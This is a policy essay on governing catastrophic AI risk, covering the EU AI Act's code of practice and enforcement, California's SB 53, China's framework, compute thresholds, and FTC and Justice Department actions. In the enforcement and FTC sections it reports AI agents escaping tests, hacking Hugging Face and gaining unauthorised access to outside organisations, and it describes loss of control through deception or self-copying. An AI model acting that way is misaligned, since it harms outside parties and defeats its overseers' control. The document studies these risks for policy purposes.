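These duties are broad, and it may be unclear how much testing is enough. A provider can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a European technical standard. If it does neither, it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### The four risks that every signatory must assess

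European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* was the work of independent experts, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its chairs included Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. Every company that signs the chapter must assess four "specified" risks:

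- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could make it much easier for someone to carry out an attack with such weapons, or make the attack much worse. Accidents also count.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, by finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
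- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the five interests in the Act's definition. The chapter's examples include discrimination and threats to economic security, damage to democratic processes, and concentration of power. For each risk on its list, a company considers what might cause it, such as a model's bias or its number of business users, and whether the risk meets the conditions in Article 3(65). It also considers how quickly the harm could happen, whether it could set off other harms, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether a few people could cause it.

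A company then writes scenarios for each systemic risk, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The testers must try to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, since a weak test would make a dangerous model look safe. In most cases the company must also bring in outside evaluators. The drafters suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

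### When a risk is acceptable

To decide whether a specified risk is acceptable, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached.

Suppose a developer defines three tiers for how much a model can help with biological weapons. A model in the lowest tier explains what is already in textbooks, one in the middle tier helps a trained biologist solve laboratory problems, and one in the top tier can guide a novice through the whole process. The developer tests a new model and places it in the middle tier. It considers this acceptable as long as filters block dangerous questions and only vetted laboratories get an unfiltered version.

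The developer must also leave a safety margin, because its testers may have missed something and users may find a way around the filters. If the model came close to the top tier, the developer might have to treat it as if it had reached it.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to act before going further, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again. It must also give the AI Office its unredacted safety framework and, before release, a report on the model.

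This is a serious commitment, but the chapter does not say how much risk is too much. The company sets that limit itself, and it usually has a strong commercial reason to release the model. But it has to justify its choice to the AI Office, and naming the next tier in advance makes the limit harder to change later.

The chapter also treats some precautions as pointless once a capability is widely available. It exempts a company from the commitment to protect a model from theft if anybody can already download a more capable one.

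### Why fundamental rights are not on the compulsory list

The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and companies that sign the chapter must consider them when they look for other risks. But a company that concludes its model poses no systemic risk to rights can skip the later steps, and one that does find such a risk can use other criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable. For biological weapons, companies must complete the later steps and use capability tiers.

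Earlier drafts of the code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, that this made a legal duty optional. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, made a similar criticism.

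The drafters' argument relies on the word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk. In a statement reproduced with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs call the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. Even a simple hiring tool can rate women lower, so discrimination does not require one of the most capable models.

This is a good reply about hiring tools, but it does not cover every threat to rights. A government that wanted to read millions of people's private messages and identify its critics would probably get much more help from a highly capable model than from a weak one. The chapter includes capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among the possible sources of systemic risk. So a company could follow the drafters' reasoning and still conclude that it had to treat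 surveillance as a systemic risk.

The Commission also seems to regard the four specified risks as an incomplete list. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside those four as large-scale harms. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so a company that assesses only the four risks could still be in breach.

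### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and writes that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models.

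Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which gives the date as 29 August, describes two groups of requests. One concerned the safety and security of models, independent external evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, concerned their compliance with copyright rules. The Office was therefore working on more than catastrophic risk even in its first weeks of enforcement. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself.

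In October Virkkunen confirmed the safety requests at a summit in Dublin. The requests concern the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

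Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and OpenAI's agent escaped during a test. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development, and signatories of the code agree to manage risks both before and after release. The answer matters for loss of control because a model that escapes during a test does so before its developer can decide whether to release it.

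etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it or have it recalled in extreme cases, and that it is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. A spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. By early December 2026, the known enforcement against developers over safety consisted of requests for information, with no fines or recalls.

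The Office may also be understaffed. When the code appeared, the code's chairs wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and thought nobody there had time to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as an example of how to recruit. It has its own headhunters, pays unusually well for a government body and makes trips to California to find candidates.

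The British institute, by contrast, has skilled evaluators but, as the chairs pointed out, no regulation to enforce. If it finds that a model can break into a company's network, it can tell ministers and the developer, but it cannot order the developer to delay the release. It also depends on developers' cooperation for early access to their models. Companies may be more willing to share what they know because the institute cannot fine them for it, but a company that stopped cooperating would lose little except goodwill.

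### Catastrophe by numbers

The EU's definition contains no number of deaths. American states have been more exact. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

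The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the $1 billion but adopts California's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same subject.

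The numbers make it clear what developers have to plan for, but they leave out a good deal that other regulators worry about:

| What a frontier model does | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Catastrophic | Probably systemic |
| Carries out an unsupervised cyber attack that causes $800 million of damage and hurts nobody | Below the threshold | Probably systemic |
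| Commits 10,000 unrelated frauds of $200,000 each | $2 billion in total, but no single incident is large enough | Possibly systemic |
| Manipulates millions of voters without anyone being hurt | Outside the definition | Probably systemic |
| Wrongly scores thousands of women as bad borrowers | Outside the definition | Systemic only if the harm is specific to the most advanced capabilities |

A monopoly over AI would also fall outside California's definition, and so would most banking crises. If many banks made the same bad loans on a model's advice, the resulting crisis would not count even if it cost far more than $1 billion, because the model would not have made a weapon, attacked anybody or escaped.

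California sets a lower threshold for reporting some incidents. A developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model that causes one death or injury, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lawmakers seem to have reasoned that smaller accidents can be early signs of larger ones, though a loss of control that hurt nobody might go unreported.

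SB 53 also covers fewer models than the EU's presumption does. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Llama 3.1, at nearly four times the EU's threshold, falls well below California's. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The thirty-person company would be exempt from those duties even if it trained such a model.

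### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, combines concerns that Western regulators often divide between different laws. It warns that people could lose control of advanced AI and that models could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also covers discrimination, effects on employment and emotional dependence on chatbots.

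The framework is guidance and creates no penalties of its own. It proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. A highly capable model would therefore deserve attention, but so might a less capable one that runs a power grid. This avoids having to choose between a model's capability and its use as the source of danger. It also gives officials much more room for judgement than a fixed threshold would, so a developer might find it hard to predict their decision.

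### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

The most common objection to the EU's rules is that the number of calculations used in training is a poor guide to what a model can do. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. In DeepSeek's own published tests, its model still beat Llama 3.1 on most tasks. Of the two, the Act presumes that only Llama 3.1 has high-impact capabilities.

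Training compute also doesn't measure the improvements a developer can make after training, such as letting a model work on each problem for longer or giving it better tools. A small model that specialises in biology might be more useful to someone making a weapon than a much larger model used mostly for writing emails, even though the small model might not count as general-purpose.

The threshold covers too many models as well as too few. The chairs drafted the Safety and Security chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and that many of these would no longer be among the most advanced. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

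Some supporters of a higher threshold are not mainly concerned with accuracy. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms. But Bengio, who has no obvious interest in reducing that burden, also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to contest the presumption.

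Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only decides which developers have to look closely. A doctor might similarly offer a heart check to everyone over 60, knowing that many of them are healthy and that some younger people are ill, because age is easy to establish and missing a disease is much worse than doing an unnecessary check. Compute is also easy to establish. According to Pinsent Masons, the Act's recitals explain that training takes considerable planning, so a developer should know before training ends that its model will pass the threshold. By contrast, developers can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

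The Act also allows for the threshold misclassifying models in either direction. A company whose model is above the threshold can show that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can add a model below it, which in principle answers the DeepSeek objection. Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

This is a convincing defence of the law as written, but it depends on the Commission using these powers. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. Yet those criteria would help officials most with a dangerous model trained with little compute. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version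 of the Act in force at the end of July, a few days before enforcement began.

Raising the compute threshold would solve only part of the problem. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in three years. A rising threshold would keep the rules focused on the most advanced models, as the definition requires, but more and more developers could build models as dangerous as today's worst while staying far below it. That may be acceptable if the main danger is that the newest models will do something nobody has prepared for. But if the danger is that a model can teach a novice to make a pathogen, regulators need to test for that ability, regardless of how much compute the model took to train or how advanced other models have become.

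## The view that existing law is enough

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, and two successive heads of the FTC have argued that regulators can do a lot without one. Lina Khan said in 2023 that AI companies were not exempt from existing laws. Andrew Ferguson, who replaced her in January 2025, said in September 2026 that there were already more than enough laws to govern AI. The laws the FTC enforces apply to nearly every business, and forbid anticompetitive conduct and deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers. Other general laws punish fraud and hacking, or make people pay for damage they carelessly cause.

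Relying on existing law is appealing partly because an agency can apply a general law as soon as a new danger appears, without waiting for Congress. The agency also doesn't have to guess which models will be dangerous in three years, as the drafters of a compute threshold do.

### Khan's and Ferguson's reasons

*FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I* (Crawford, 2023) reports that Khan, speaking at Stanford University in November 2023, accepted that much about AI's future was uncertain but said the FTC would not let companies use "claims of innovation" as cover for breaking the law. She seems to have reasoned that the conduct can be familiar even when the product is new. A cloud provider that makes coercive demands on AI startups is exploiting its control of something scarce, as railways and telephone companies did.

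But Khan thought some of the FTC's remedies were too weak, even though she considered the existing prohibitions broad enough. In 2021 the Supreme Court had limited the agency's ability to penalise companies and get money back for consumers, and she asked Congress to let it recover money from fraud. She also worried that AI would make scams far more common while it remained unclear who was liable for them.

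Ferguson's reasons are harder to infer from his public remarks. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that in September 2026 he suggested developers should be liable for any harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. On this view, Congress does not have to pass a new law to make those developers liable.

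The two chairs differ mainly over power and speed. Khan feared concentrated control of AI's key inputs. Ferguson is less worried about model developers' power, and he serves an administration that sees AI as a race. According to ChannelNews, an unnamed senior FTC official told the New York Post that the United States absolutely had to win the race to superintelligence, and that the agency was not telling companies to stop. Khan also wanted the country to lead, but she argued at Stanford that its lead came partly from antitrust enforcement.

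### The FTC's investigation

Under Khan, the FTC studied how Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, affected competition. Under Ferguson, the agency says the AI race must be won, but it has also opened a formal investigation into what the models themselves might do, which it confirmed on 30 September 2026. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) contrasts the earlier study with this investigation, which is about the risks AI poses to consumers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of AI agents going out of control.

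The investigation is based on the FTC Act, the federal law against unfair or deceptive practices. ChannelNews reports that the FTC was preparing civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, to make executives hand over documents and testify about the dangers their products allegedly pose to Americans. The investigation also involves METR, which has examined safety incidents for the AI companies.

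Accounts differ on when the FTC investigation began. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the agency opened it "this summer". Keith repeats a report that it had been under way for months, while the FTC official quoted by ChannelNews said Ferguson had launched it a few weeks earlier. A start in July or August would roughly fit all three. ChannelNews also cites Reuters as reporting that the FTC's concerns predated the July attack on Hugging Face, but an agency can have concerns long before it opens an investigation.

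The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop* on 15 October. The agency confirmed the subpoenas the same day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also plans to question top executives and later send demands to other AI companies, and that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before.

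### How a warning about humanity becomes a consumer matter

The FTC cannot sue a company for endangering humanity. It has to show that the company did something deceptive or unfair.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. When an executive says something like this, the FTC can ask what he knows about his company's products and whether the company told its customers the same thing. That may be why the subpoenas cover marketing materials as well as records of incidents.

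Suppose an AI company tells businesses that its agent always stays within the limits they set, but has internal records of the agent repeatedly escaping from tests. That would be ordinary deception, and the FTC could prove it without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. A general warning about where the industry is heading would be much harder to use in such a case, since it isn't a claim about any product.

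Unfairness does not require a lie. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. A shop's customers cannot check its servers, and the shop usually saves little by leaving them unprotected. The same reasoning could apply to a company that tests a hacking agent on computers it has not properly isolated from the internet, because the people whose data the agent might reach do not know about the test.

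This translation leaves some things out. As with the thirty-person company, most victims might not be the developer's customers, and a court may not accept that every injury to the public is an injury to consumers. The word "likely" is a bigger problem. A one-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, which would be appalling for any ordinary product, but few judges would call a one-in-10,000 event likely. They would also have to weigh the risk against the benefits that millions of people get from the model every day.

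### The administration's case against new rules

The Trump administration's main argument is that new rules would make the United States lose its lead in AI. In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Donald Trump linked leadership in AI to national and economic security and accused his predecessor of trying to "paralyze" the industry. The Attorney General's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes his argument that 50 different sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for startups. A company with thirty employees can't hire lawyers in every state the way a large company can.

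That memo concerned a task force whose job was to challenge state AI laws in court. State laws such as California's SB 53 are also existing law, so the administration's position is that existing federal law is enough and that some states already regulate AI too much.

The administration has paid some attention to the danger from advanced models. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which again rejects "overly burdensome regulation". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the order also set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release, apparently because of their cyber capabilities. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took a similar position at the UN Security Council in September. Mondaq's *Executive Order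 Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports that he opposed new international governance structures but supported model testing and law enforcement against harmful uses.

### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

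- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and make sure that problems are fixed

The accord has no penalties, and Trump described it as morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could keep their promises while testing for different things. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops, which is awkward for anyone who thinks existing law is enough.

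Existing law could still give the accord some force. If a company advertised its outside audits to customers and then skipped them, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court deciding whether a developer had been careless could then ask why the developer had no outside evaluator when its competitors did. This would take years, and somebody would probably have to be harmed first.

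### "Super Intelligence"

Trump also told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", in an executive order he signed on the same day as the accord (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The FDA (2026), which regulates food and medicines, explains that this applies to letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Trump had complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, says that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

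This is framing in Entman's sense, since the order stresses opportunity and does not mention danger. But "superintelligence" is an odd choice of word, because researchers have long used it for a hypothetical system that far exceeds people at almost everything, and many of those who fear human extinction have such a system in mind.

For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as the term it replaced, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. It therefore includes both a simple model that ranks job applications and the most advanced model in the world. The order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. Arnold & Porter note that if Congress adopted a different definition, that could change which products fall under laws that use the current one.

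### The Justice Department's task force and guidance

The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the 13 October memo that created it. The task force organises the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, keeps investigations from overlapping and recommends priorities. It also works with the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up in October to coordinate federal policy, and advises on new laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, it has absorbed the group that the Attorney General announced in January.

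The memo describes the danger as misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. Prosecutors are used to dealing with them. In this description, AI is a valuable American technology that criminals may misuse, and the model itself is hardly a source of danger.

The Department of Justice (2026) paid more attention to companies' own controls on 3 December, when it announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, said companies should limit what their AI agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing.

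*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page memo from the US Department of Justice. Under the memo, prosecutors may ask a company what its AI is authorised to do, how it tracks risks and how managers learn about incidents. Instructing an AI system to follow the law is not enough to show that a compliance programme works. But the department states that it will not be a "general regulator" of AI and that the guidance creates no new legal obligations.

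A company is not criminally liable merely because its AI system does something nobody planned. Prosecutors will look for people who took part willingly or deliberately avoided finding out. They may also give a company credit for a sensible programme, even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. This is reasonable in criminal law, since a company that expected punishment for every accident would have less reason to report one. It also means that a sincere, well-run company could lose control of a dangerous model without committing a crime.

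### What existing law can reach before a disaster

Defenders of existing law can point out that it can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful now. This works well for ordinary accidents. If a company has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a hack that costs others $50 million, the expected damage is $5 million a year, and the company should be willing to spend up to that much on prevention.

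Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, because it can lose no more than it has. Liability alone therefore gives it a reason to spend only one hundredth of what the precautions would be worth to everyone. Executives also care about their reputations and their own lives, and a richer company has more to lose. But a thirty-person company with a dangerous disease model has very little to lose, and nobody could enforce liability after human extinction.

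Officials can sometimes step in earlier, depending on what they can prove:

| Danger | Can officials act before the main harm? |
|---|---|
| A company lies to customers about its safety tests | Yes, because the lie is already illegal |
| A company keeps testing agents that have escaped before | Probably, because the earlier incidents are evidence that further injury is likely |
| A customer uses a model to prepare a biological attack | Yes against the customer, if investigators find out in time, but usually not against an honest developer |
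| A model escapes for the first time, without any warning signs | Hardly, because nobody has lied, intended harm or ignored a known danger |
| Many banks rely on the same flawed model | Hardly, unless the vendor misled them, because each bank made a lawful choice |

The second row is the best argument for the view. Every incident that a company discloses makes the next one easier to foresee, and so harder to excuse. OpenAI could plausibly say that nobody expected its agents to attack Hugging Face, but that would be less plausible if it happened again. The standard of care can therefore rise without anyone amending a statute.

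The FTC could also use an incident to set rules for a company's future conduct. When it settles a case about careless data security, it often requires the company to run a security programme and submit to outside assessments for many years. A similar settlement with an AI developer could make the accord's outside audits compulsory for that company. The developer would in effect be under rules much like those in the EU's code of practice, but they would apply only to that developer and only after a violation. It is unclear whether the FTC would go that far, given its official's assurance that nothing in the investigation should get in the way of winning the race.

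So existing law can do most about dangers that first appear as smaller accidents or as lies by developers. Officials have had several such warnings about escaping agents. They might get none about a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, because it could answer thousands of harmless biology questions before someone who wanted to cause harm asked for that help. Testing before release could reveal the danger, but a developer that skipped the test and was honest about it might not have broken any federal law.

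## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to everyday harm

Officials who want to protect individuals first often argue both that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms and, as Vestager claims, that governments will handle threats to humanity better if they deal with threats to individuals first. The UK's House of Lords called fears of human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

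The first claim is about how people and agencies divide their attention, and the second is about what prevents catastrophes. Either could be true without the other. A government might have enough staff to work on both problems and still find that fair mortgage lending does nothing to prevent an engineered disease.

### What extinction headlines do to public concern

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

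In each of Hoes and Gilardi's studies, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

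The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Earlier study | Adjusted P | Study 3 | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | below 0.01 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
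| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | below 0.01 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | 0.37 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | 0.051 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, although the effect was less certain when Study 3 used a ten-point scale. They did not lower people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, and in Study 1 they raised them. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

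The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the strongest support for the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 did not replicate it in a larger sample. The published figures imply that Study 3's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. However, Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and people rated every statement, whereas in Study 2 they rated one of each kind.

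Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is simply untrue. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias, but it is too strong as a claim about governments.

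### Why regulators may differ from the public

The experiments measured people's concern, which has no fixed total, so a respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten. Critics of the extinction debate are often worried about staff, money and time in parliament, which are limited. An agency with a hundred investigators, for example, has fewer available for everyday harm if it assigns some to catastrophic risk.

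The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines in 2024, and the debate had become much more prominent by September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew more than 110 million views on X. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". But according to Axios, Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

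If voters keep worrying about bias and jobs after reading about extinction, as the experiments suggest, politicians gain little by dropping those subjects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think campaigns centred on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They work for campaign and policy groups, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed.

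There is much less evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. It also says that the Zurich experiments leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To settle the question, researchers would have to count hearings, staff and budgets over several years and determine whether work on everyday harm fell because work on catastrophe rose.

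*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into stages and questions each one. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper replies that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. It treats the worry about technology executives as more plausible, since an executive who resists regulation while promising self-regulation could well distract from harms their products cause today.

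### The AI Act's timetable as a test

The EU's timetable could be read as a case of displacement. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its full powers over the developers of advanced models. Companies that sell AI for hiring, lending and the other uses listed in Annex III were due to start checking it for bias on the same day, but a law that came into force less than a week earlier postponed that duty by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The law also gave AI in regulated products, such as medical software, an extra year, until 2 August 2028.

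The postponement will also affect which systems must comply after those dates. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A vendor therefore has 16 more months to launch a hiring model that might never have to comply.

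The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and other bodies needed to check compliance. Lawmakers thought that enforcing the original dates would raise costs without good reason. The European Parliament, which approved the change by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, also wanted the standards and support measures in place first (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). None of these reasons involves catastrophe or a need to move staff to advanced models.

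The official explanation is plausible because the two sets of rules need very different preparation. The Commission alone supervises advanced models, and the code of practice has a safety chapter that its drafters expected to apply to only a few companies. The high-risk rules require authorities in every member state, outside bodies to assess some products, and standards that work for both exam software and border control.

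The code for general-purpose models was ready in July 2025. That November, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) still listed guidelines on high-risk classification, high-risk requirements and fundamental rights assessments as under preparation. A sceptic could argue that officials chose this order, but it also fits the legal timetable. The duties on general-purpose models already applied by November, while the high-risk duties were not due until the following August at the earliest. Officials following that timetable would have finished the code first even if they considered biased hiring the greater danger.

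Pressure to reduce costs for business is a better rival explanation. The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring of 2025 and 513 to a later call for evidence, and held many private meetings. It reported broad support for simpler rules and estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million. These figures don't show how much any company influenced the result. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* says businesses were worried about the August 2026 date because standards and guidelines were lacking. Industry pressure is also hard to separate from missing standards, since a missing standard is a good reason for a company to ask for more time.

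The delay was also part of a much wider programme to simplify EU law. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), counts ten simplification packages since February 2025, in fields that include agriculture, chemicals, cars and food safety. Fear of superintelligence did not cause the changes to farm rules, and the same push for lighter regulation would probably have reached the rules for high-risk AI even if no one had discussed extinction.

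Lawmakers also continued to address harm to individuals. The amendments to the EU AI Act include a new ban on nonconsensual AI-made sexual images, which also covers child sexual abuse material. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendments left existing prohibitions in force.

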